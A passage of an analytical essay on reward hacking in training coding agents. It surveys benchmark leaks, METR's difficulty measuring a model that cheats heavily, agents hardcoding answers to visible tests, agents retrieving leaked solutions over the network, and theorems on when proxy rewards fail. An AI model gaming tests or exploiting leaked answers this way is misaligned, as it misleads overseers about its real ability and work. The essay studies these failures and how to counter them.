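| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the ordinary score rose by almost 15 points, but the restricted score rose by only 6. More than half of the apparent progress on this benchmark depended on access to the histories and the internet. The tests still worked, since each Claude version scored higher than the previous one under restricted conditions.

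The pattern doesn't hold for every family of models. The two GPT models had similar gaps, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points, though it scored well below Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's gap was between 4 and 5 points at its three lowest effort settings and 8 to 9 at its two highest. Greater ability or effort can expose a leak, but how much a model uses it also seems to depend on its training. Jain notes that the prompt matters too, and that models told to keep working without stopping made more attempts at hacking.

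There is also some evidence that newer models cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on coding problems that have no honest solution. Without a prompt against hacking, the rate was 37.5% for Mythos Preview and 45.0% for the older Opus 4.6. With such a prompt, the rate was 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. These figures are second-hand, and impossible problems measure willingness to cheat more than skill at finding shortcuts.

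In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that its estimate of one model's ability could change more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating. METR measures ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests include over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

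| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule has the same drawback as Qwen's clean score, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Discarding those attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

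METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The results show that a fixed set of tasks can be a poor measure of a strong model that looks for loopholes, but not whether training on similar tests caused that behaviour.

### Longer projects and more searching

The repair tasks involve small changes to existing software. *SpecBench* covers 30 much larger projects, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

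This gap grew with the size of the project. At the 90th percentile of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines.

A search program repeatedly prompted these agents for revisions and used the visible test scores to decide which version to develop. None of the agents learned from the tests through reinforcement learning, but selecting by visible score was enough to favour a hack. On one task, the agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them, but none of the hidden ones. The search program chose this later version because it scored higher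 on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share the information they needed. Although the agent wasn't trying to cheat, a reward based on the visible tests would still have given this database the maximum score.

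More searching did not reliably close the gap. An earlier version of the project, included as an appendix, measured this on 43 tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors. The agent tried to make one component faster, and the team then measured whether training a whole model became faster too. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. These figures overstate hacking somewhat, because a real improvement to one component can be too small to speed up the whole system.

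Adding visible tests that combine features also had mixed results. On a database task, it cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. The team suggests that better tests help when the agent can do the work and only lacks a signal, but can backfire when the work is too hard.

Even a careful human supervisor can miss what a test suite leaves out. The team ran SpecBench's compiler tests on another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It had passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, and it scored 97.8% on the visible tests but 83.3% on the hidden ones. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard suite did not test for.

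### Leaks in later training runs

Other developers have since reported the same problem. Early in training, models in *Maco-RL* (2026) earned rewards by finding existing solutions in their environments. The team removed the leftover solutions and stopped changes to protected test files from affecting the score. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's model, warns that training can reinforce this behaviour and raise scores without improving the model's work. Its team also found many possible exploits that it had never seen during training and that its existing clean-up did not cover.

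After developers close one leak, an agent can find another. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 training environments gave the model some form of the reference answer, most often through feedback or error messages. After the developers removed solutions from the project histories in one set of tasks, the model obtained them over the network instead in 24 of 66 audited attempts. Leaks also occurred outside software. In an environment that involved betting on cricket, the model's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. The model may have done better because it had read about the matches in its original training text, and cutting off the network wouldn't remove that knowledge.

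These reports show that developers keep having to make repairs, but they aren't controlled tests of whether every fixed reward fails. A team that finds a leak closes it and carries on, so nobody sees how the unrepaired version would have done. Most repairs also changed what the agent could reach without changing the scoring rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes changes to both. Beam's developers removed later history and graded each patch in a separate environment, and they changed the reward by adding the judge that gives hacks a zero.

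*SWE-Master* (2026) suggests that agents do not always find another way around a block. Its developers blocked attempts to retrieve solutions throughout fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the environment returned a warning whenever the model tried. When they lifted the restriction on version-control commands after training, the model's performance fell slightly. They suggest that the model had never learned to use such shortcuts well, so its attempts at them worked less often than ordinary debugging. If so, a simple block in place from the start may keep working longer than one added after the agent has learned to exploit the leak.

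## What the theorems say about fixed rewards

If a fixed reward function gave each attempt exactly the score that the people who set the task would give it, higher reward would always mean better work, however capable the agent became. So it is false that every fixed reward eventually fails. The serious claim is that fixed rewards eventually fail when people have to specify them with a finite number of tests, examples or comparisons.

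*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the Qwen team, calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective", citing work by Joar Skalse and colleagues. It also relies on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, in a footnote. Neither result shows that failure is inevitable. Other theorems come closer to showing this, but they need stronger assumptions.

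### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies by their value, which is the average total reward a policy earns. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the value under the true reward and J₂ is the value under the proxy. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising J₂ can never lower J₁.

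"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. This proxy is unhackable, meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower total for the owner. Raising the score by one point adds a point for the owner, and leaving the kitchen dirty can lose at most one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth one point to the owner, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth two.

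The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy counts only the attic, so it values the policies at 1 and 0.9. Their true values, which count both rooms, are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

In Theorem 1, Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy in the set the same value or rank them all exactly as the true reward does. Containing an open set means that the set includes some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem allows both.

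This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which value rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ, some small step raises one value and lowers the other, and an open set of policies has room for small steps in every direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper about agents that plan with faulty simulations, derives the same theorem from a more general result that doesn't require value to be a weighted sum.

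Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot is restricted to a finite list of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Restricting the robot to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that act almost deterministically, does not make such a proxy possible, because both sets still contain open sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original theorem omitted. The policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line, because two rewards that vary along a line either agree everywhere or disagree everywhere.

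A language model fits neither case. Its probabilities vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible policies, but these are only a small part of all policies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20 possible four-token openings, and an unrestricted policy could have a separate next-token distribution after each one. A model with a few trillion parameters can't adjust all of these distributions independently, so its policies contain no open set and Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a proxy is unhackable and another where the same proxy is hackable.

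The theorem is hardly needed for a test suite. If a policy can learn to write the same incorrect patch every time, and the suite accepts that patch, the policy earns a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 0. A policy that writes a correct patch nine times in ten and otherwise fails earns 0.9 on both. The suite is hackable in the formal sense because the first policy has a higher proxy value than the second but a lower true value.

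But hackability means only that such a pair of policies exists. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one, and the definition includes reversals of any size, even harmless ones. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is learning to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would count as a reversal, though the robot would be very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its task. Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", so their theorem can't support the Qwen team's word "inevitable".

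Each new version of the verifier is another proxy, hackable under the same conditions as the old one, so the theorem gives no reason to change the verifier rather than keep it.

Less strict definitions of hackability give more hopeful answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. The two-room proxy is not hackable by this definition if the reference robot cleans each room half the time, because that robot averages 1.5 points, while any policy that maximises the proxy cleans at least two rooms.

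The size of a verifier's errors matters too. Suppose a graded verifier's score is never more than 0.05 away from the true reward. Then any policy change that raises the average score by more than 0.1 must also raise the average true reward. This guarantee doesn't hold for pass-or-fail tests, because when a test accepts a wrong answer, its score is off by a full point.

### Why Rice's theorem doesn't settle it

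Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, such as "adds one month correctly to every date". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has the property. The Qwen team treats this as independent support for its view that verification can only approximate the intent.

Training only needs a verifier that works on the programs the policy writes, not on every possible program, and engineers can also limit the inputs and the running time. For example, a test can run a patch on all 73,049 dates from 1900 to 2099 and fail it if any answer is wrong or takes longer than a second. This test always finishes, and for those dates it can check exactly what the maintainers asked for.

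A verifier can also reject anything it can't confirm is correct. A proof checker, for example, accepts a program only with a valid proof that the program meets its specification. Rice's theorem implies that such a verifier will reject some correct programs, but not that it will accept any incorrect ones.

The theorem also doesn't depend on capability. The property is undecidable whether a weak or a strong model writes the program, so the theorem can't explain why a verifier that worked last month would fail on a better policy. Any verifier that always finishes misjudges some program. A stronger policy could conceivably write that program, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this. An updated verifier is also an algorithm, so the theorem still applies under co-evolution.

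The Qwen team has a better argument, which is that intent is hard to state. Rice's theorem applies to a property that someone has already defined exactly, and the maintainers of most software never define what they intend that precisely.

### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, do prove that failure is inevitable, but in a more specific model. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes and rises whenever any of those does. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

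Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The example represents limited attention and space by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

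| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility first rises and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Their main theorem shows that true utility falls without limit, whatever method the robot uses to optimise, if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

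These assumptions fit some coding rewards better than others. In the model, an agent can always increase the proxy reward a little by sacrificing something the proxy leaves out. A pass-or-fail test has a maximum reward, so once a patch for the date library passes, making the code less readable doesn't increase the reward. This saturation makes training harder, but it removes the incentive to keep sacrificing readability. A reward for speed fits the model better, because programmers can often make code slightly faster by making it less clear.

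*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar idea from the economics of incentive contracts to AI agents and calls reward hacking a "structural inevitability". It also concludes that hacking grows without bound as agents gain more tools. This second conclusion depends on an axiom that the number of ways quality can vary grows combinatorially with the number of tools, while evaluation grows at most linearly. If a few end-to-end tests cover many combinations of tools, evaluation may keep up better than the paper assumes.

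Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from slightly more of it, divided by the resources this uses. In the example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy covers the right attributes. By the midway point, all four sensitivities are 0.1, so the person should stop the robot.

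"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that a proxy reward covering the attributes to which the person's utility is most sensitive guarantees some improvement, as long as the robot wastes no resources. If the person keeps choosing new proxies this way and the robot moves slowly enough between updates, utility keeps improving until it is equally sensitive to too many attributes. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because a content recommender, for example, could destroy a great deal of diversity for almost no ad revenue.

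A fixed proxy is also safe if the robot can hold every missing attribute constant. In the example, this would prevent all progress, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. Combining the two methods works better. A proxy for revenue and diversity, with the other two attributes held constant, moves both to 5 and raises utility from 16 to 18. A second proxy, for engagement and well-being, then raises utility to 20, the maximum.

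These results support the Qwen team's cycle of repairs more directly than Skalse and colleagues' theorem does. But they assume that the person always knows how much each attribute matters, including those the proxy leaves out. The team itself argues that people often discover what they want only when something violates it.

### How much a reward would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. The designer writes a proxy reward in advance, without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. The agent knows its environment and chooses whatever policy earns the most proxy reward. This reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

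In these theorems, an outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between two baselines. One is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the goal, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's, which is expected to do far worse.

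Their first theorem sets a minimum on the information the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold. It is easiest to see in their simplest case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe:

information ≥ (1 ÷ a) × D(t ‖ s)

Here a is the chance that any given outcome is attainable, s is the share of outcomes that are safe, and t is the required probability of a safe result. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and s. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants at least a 50% chance of a safe result. Then D is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99), or about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

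The factor of a million arises because the agent picks the highest-ranked outcome on the proxy that it can attain. The designer doesn't know which outcome that will be, so roughly the top million all have to be good choices.

In this example the minimum is only about 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum would be impractically large in reality. They suggest that for a coding agent, specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of them would be. Safe outcomes may well be extremely rare among all possible histories of a software system, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

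The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, so the agent needs to attain only one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may be about equally hard to attain. But broad groups would help a great deal. A rule against editing test files, for example, covers an enormous number of outcomes.

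The third theorem is more hopeful. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy, optimised to some limited level, does better than the harmless baseline, provided that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out differently. A fixed reward can therefore be useful for a limited agent even if it would be dangerous for a perfect one.

This result comes closer than the other theorems to the Qwen team's claim, because the danger comes from the agent's competence. It shows that a perfect optimiser needs a reward with enough information in it, but not that every fixed reward ends in catastrophe. Real training is also far from perfect optimisation. Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the reward while the agent works would ease the problem, but they don't settle under what conditions this would succeed.

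### A limit on what comparisons can buy

In a similar model, improvement is limited but no catastrophe occurs. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) consider a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of responses. They assume a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant.

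The developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data term comes from counting the responses that appear in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The K term arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best response.

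With p = 0.01 and a large enough K, 10,000 comparisons limit the potential gain to about 3.3σ. A hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 37%, to about 4.5σ. A limit of 6σ would take about 3.3 billion comparisons. Random mistakes in the comparisons don't change the limit. Aouad and colleagues also show that when K and the amount of relevant data are large, well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

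They tested the formula using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true reward. As proxies, they trained Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the larger model's comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they picked the response that the proxy scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. They varied the number of candidates and recorded the highest average true reward that any number produced.

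With the smallest proxy and error-free comparisons, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so this result barely distinguishes the two. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively. The predicted curve had a clearer advantage with the two larger proxies. But the experiments selected among existing responses and did not train a policy, and they used another model in place of human judgment.

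More data or a larger K never lowers the bound, and a policy could approach it and simply stop improving, so the bound doesn't imply that performance under a fixed reward will decline. The bound suggests that K should grow roughly with log(pM). Optimising beyond that point can't raise the limit and may lead to the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

The bound depends on people choosing the comparisons before they see the prompt or know anything about the rewards. If they instead compared only responses relevant to the prompt, the same argument would apply with p = 1. Ten thousand such comparisons would have the same limit as a million chosen in advance, but would help with only that prompt. Aouad and colleagues leave for future work the case where people choose comparisons in response to earlier results. The bound also doesn't cover test suites, which apply a rule to any number of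 attempts and don't learn from comparisons.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Repairing a reward requires some way of finding its errors. Moya and colleagues divide attempts into correct ones, errors the verifier accepts and errors it rejects. They prove that the training record alone isn't enough to find the reward's errors, even when it includes every prompt, attempt and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. This record contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

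Suppose patches A and B for the date library both pass the verifier. A may be correct while B contains a special case for January, the reverse may be true, or both may be correct. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record.

Three limits follow from this. Under Proposition 4.1, an alarm that relies only on the record can't detect accepted errors, because it goes off equally often whether or not they are present. Under Proposition 4.2, even someone who knows that errors exist can't reliably pick them out. For any method and any passing attempt, there is a possible truth, consistent with the record, under which the method mislabels that attempt at least half the time.

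Proposition 4.3 shows that no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct attempts rarer. An update that makes B less likely and A more likely is right in one situation and wrong in the other. A KL penalty can't guarantee this either, because it depends only on the policy and the verifier.

The propositions rule out guarantees that hold for every possible truth when nobody has reason to think one truth more plausible than another. In practice, people do have such reasons. A programmer who reads patch B will recognise the special case, and a language model that has learned about calendars may too. Both use knowledge that the verdicts don't contain. The propositions therefore don't show that monitors like the Qwen team's must fail.

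The theorems also don't show that a fixed verifier makes errors. A perfect verifier would leave an equally ambiguous record, so rising rewards can't prove whether a verifier works. In co-evolution, a new verifier built only from the old one's verdicts therefore isn't guaranteed to be better. Someone has to add information about correctness from another source, for example by auditing some of the attempts.

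### Possible failure, inevitable failure and limited gain

None of these theorems proves that every fixed reward must eventually fail, because none derives inevitable failure from assumptions that hold for every reward people can write. Skalse and colleagues prove that failure is possible under broad conditions. This is a good reason to inspect a policy's work, but the result applies equally to a verifier that engineers update every week. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that failure is inevitable for proxies that can always be increased at the expense of something they omit. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on gain, which can hold even if a reward never does any harm.

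A developer would respond differently in each case. If failure is merely possible, keeping the verifier and checking samples of the work may be enough. If continued optimisation is bound to cause harm, the developer has to stop in time, constrain the policy or change the proxy. If the policy has gained all it can from the available comparisons, the developer needs more or better-chosen data, but the existing reward may still be sound. The theorems can't determine which case applies to a particular coding agent, because that depends on what its verifier checks and which attempts the policy learns to make.

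## Where a fixed reward keeps working

Chess is an exception to the Qwen team's premise in *The Verification Horizon* that "intent cannot be measured directly". The people who train a chess program want it to win under the rules, and the rules determine whether it has won. A program that can only make legal moves cannot hack that reward, so the main remaining threat is saturation.

### Opponents that improve

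DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Each game gave a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A neural network estimated the likely result from each position and suggested promising moves, and a search algorithm used these estimates and suggestions to choose each move. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the final results. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout, but because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent improved whenever the network did.

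The Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, shows what a fixed opponent would have cost. It predicts that a player rated d points above an opponent will score on average

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a win. Leaving draws aside, a player that has gained 400 points on a fixed opponent wins 91% of its games, and one that has gained 800 wins 99%. AlphaZero didn't use group-relative advantages, but they make the loss easy to see. A group of eight games would all end the same way 47% of the time at the first level and 92% of the time at the second. Against an equally strong opponent the figure is below 1%, however strong both players are.

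Self-play can still stall. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so the results can't guide further learning, but none is needed. A more serious problem arises when the results are still informative but the player cycles through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns only to beat its previous version can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, winning each time. Keeping a range of old versions as opponents helps, and the rule for winning can stay the same.

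### Exact checkers and inexact statements

Mathematical proofs can be checked exactly. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Developers can keep using the same checker to reward their models even as the models improve a great deal. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that one recent prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, solves nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems.

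A model stops learning from a fixed set of theorems once it can prove all of them. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports results for a model trained on rewards from program verifiers, which check proofs that programs meet their specifications. On tasks held out from training, the model's success rate rose from 56.3% to 100% on one benchmark and from 66.1% to 93.5% on another. To keep learning from tasks like those in the first benchmark, the model would need harder programs, but it would not need a better verifier.

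That team also let an integrity audit overrule the verifier. An exact checker needs a safeguard like this because it establishes only that a program meets the specification it was given. Tan's master's thesis shows the problem with weak specifications using Dafny, a language in which each method has a contract stating what must hold before and after it runs. If the date library's contract required only that the result be a valid date, a method that always returned 1 January would pass.

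Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny tasks. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. Programs that altered the contract or switched verification off earned 0. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

That average can overstate the share of programs that verified, because a program that builds but doesn't verify still earns 0.1. A reward of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of programs verified, or that none did and 22% built. The ambiguity is smaller at the peak of about 0.58, where at least 53% of programs must have verified even if all the others built (0.53 + 0.1 × 0.47 ≈ 0.58).

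Most of the programs at the peak therefore verified, but some did nothing useful. Tan read the model's answers to five of the tasks at successive checkpoints. The contract for one, a packing problem, required only that the answer be zero or more, and the model's program returned zero. Another contract contained a helper function that already calculated the answer, so the model's program called it. Both programs met their contracts, so Dafny was correct to verify them.

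Tan then had a language model rate a wider pool of 2,334 tasks for how well each contract matched its description, how much of the solution the contract gave away and how hard the task was. Of these, 1,149 passed. Training on the filtered tasks was much harder, and the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A later system that let the model see Dafny's error messages and try up to four times verified 31.1% of held-out tasks.

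The thesis summarises this as an increase in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is more than the comparison supports. The 9.7% is actually an average reward of 0.097, which could come entirely from partial credit. The later system also used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and had four attempts instead of one. A fairer baseline is the same larger model before its training, which had a verified pass rate of 5.4% within four attempts.

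Weak statements also occur in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements so empty that proving them means nothing and others that nobody could prove. Repairing a statement doesn't require changing the checker, but it can take a lot of expertise. Tan notes that a team of mathematicians formalising a recent theorem needed a month just to write the statement in Lean.

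### Scores without a ceiling

A pass-or-fail test has a top score, but a reward for reducing running time has no practical maximum until the program nears the limits of the hardware. If the date library's maintainers want faster code and the reward is the time saved, eight correct patches will usually earn eight different scores, and the fastest will keep giving the others a new time to beat.

A designer can lose this advantage by adding a threshold. In its optimisation tasks, *Multi-step SWE* gives a reward of 1 if the library's outputs are correct and its speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. A policy that reliably met both conditions would get a reward of 1 every time, so it would have no incentive to make the library any faster. The correctness check is worth keeping in any version because it prevents the easiest hack, returning a wrong answer quickly.

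Even when the outputs are correct, the benchmark can overstate the overall speed-up, because it takes the geometric mean across several functions and counts any slowdown as no change. Suppose an agent doubles the speed of two functions and halves the speed of two others. The true geometric mean is 1, or no overall gain, but the benchmark's formula gives the fourth root of 2 × 2 × 1 × 1, or about 1.41. A policy trained on this measure could learn to speed up some functions while slowing down others.

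Timing errors set another limit. Suppose eight patches all take ten seconds and the clock is off by a few hundredths of a second each time. The scores then differ only because of noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies that noise. Progress can also stop much earlier if the policy keeps refining one algorithm and never tries a better one. And although a reward for speed avoids saturation, it also creates the pressure described earlier to sacrifice whatever the reward omits, such as readable code.

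### New tasks under an old rule

Where there is no opponent and no open-ended score, developers can keep the reward rule and replace the tasks. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, one model both generates the tasks and solves them. In one exercise, the model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program and records the output. The same model is then given the program and the input, predicts the output, and earns a reward if its prediction matches what Python recorded.

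The generator's reward keeps the difficulty near the solver's limit. It is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise one minus the success rate. The generator gets 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. Once the solver masters a kind of task, the generator gets no reward for it and has to find something harder. Models trained this way improved on ordinary tests of programming and mathematics, although people had written none of the training tasks. Running the programs in Python gives exact answers, but predicting what a short program will do is very different from maintaining a large one.

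*Socratic-SWE* (2026) applies a similar loop to software repair:

1. The generator receives a code repository, a skill distilled from records of earlier attempts, and evidence of the solver's current weaknesses.
2. It writes a repair task together with the tests that will score it.
3. The system checks the task's format, its grounding in the repository, whether it runs, and whether it makes sense, and discards any task that fails one of these checks.
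4. The solver makes several attempts, and the system calculates how learning from them would change the solver.
5. The generator earns more if that change points in the same direction as the change produced by a separate set of validation tasks.

This reward also discourages tasks that are too easy or too hard, at least if the calculation uses group-relative advantages. Unlike a reward based on the success rate, it is also unlikely to favor tasks with unreliable tests. Such tasks produce mixed results, just as moderately difficult ones do, so Absolute Zero's rule would reward them highly. But learning from random verdicts is unlikely to resemble learning from the validation tasks. This protection depends on the quality of the validation tasks. And since the generator writes new tests each time, only the instruction to run them stays fixed on the solver's side.

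In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) automated the production of whole families of tasks. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and had it write eight environments for each. Each environment is a program that generates random puzzles at five levels of difficulty and checks the answers. One of them fills a grid with numbers and asks for the path from corner to corner with the smallest sum, and its verifier calculates that path by a standard method. The team discarded environments that a model judged faulty and those whose higher levels were no harder for Claude, which left 418.

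A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then trained on about 16,000 of these puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on school mathematics problems that were not in the training data. On a harder version of BIG-Bench, it rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, only 1.2 points above the score from always giving each task's most common answer.

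Training on more kinds of puzzles helped more than training on more puzzles. With the total number of puzzles held constant, training on 400 environments gave a score of 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25. This is a problem for training indefinitely on one perfect rule. A rule for checking sorted lists will never fail, and the lists can always get longer, but the policy may learn little except how to sort.

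He et al. wrote all their environments before training began and matched the difficulty to Claude's ability, so all five levels could become too easy for a better policy. Longer grids are easy to add, but a new kind of puzzle needs a new verifier, which could introduce errors.

### Errors that a policy cannot use

The verifiers discussed so far are exact or close to it. Many others are not, and training often works anyway. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they chose groups of attempts at random and reversed every result in those groups.

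After clean training, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 validation problems. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was about two points lower with 30% reversed, and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at 30% and below. At 20%, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

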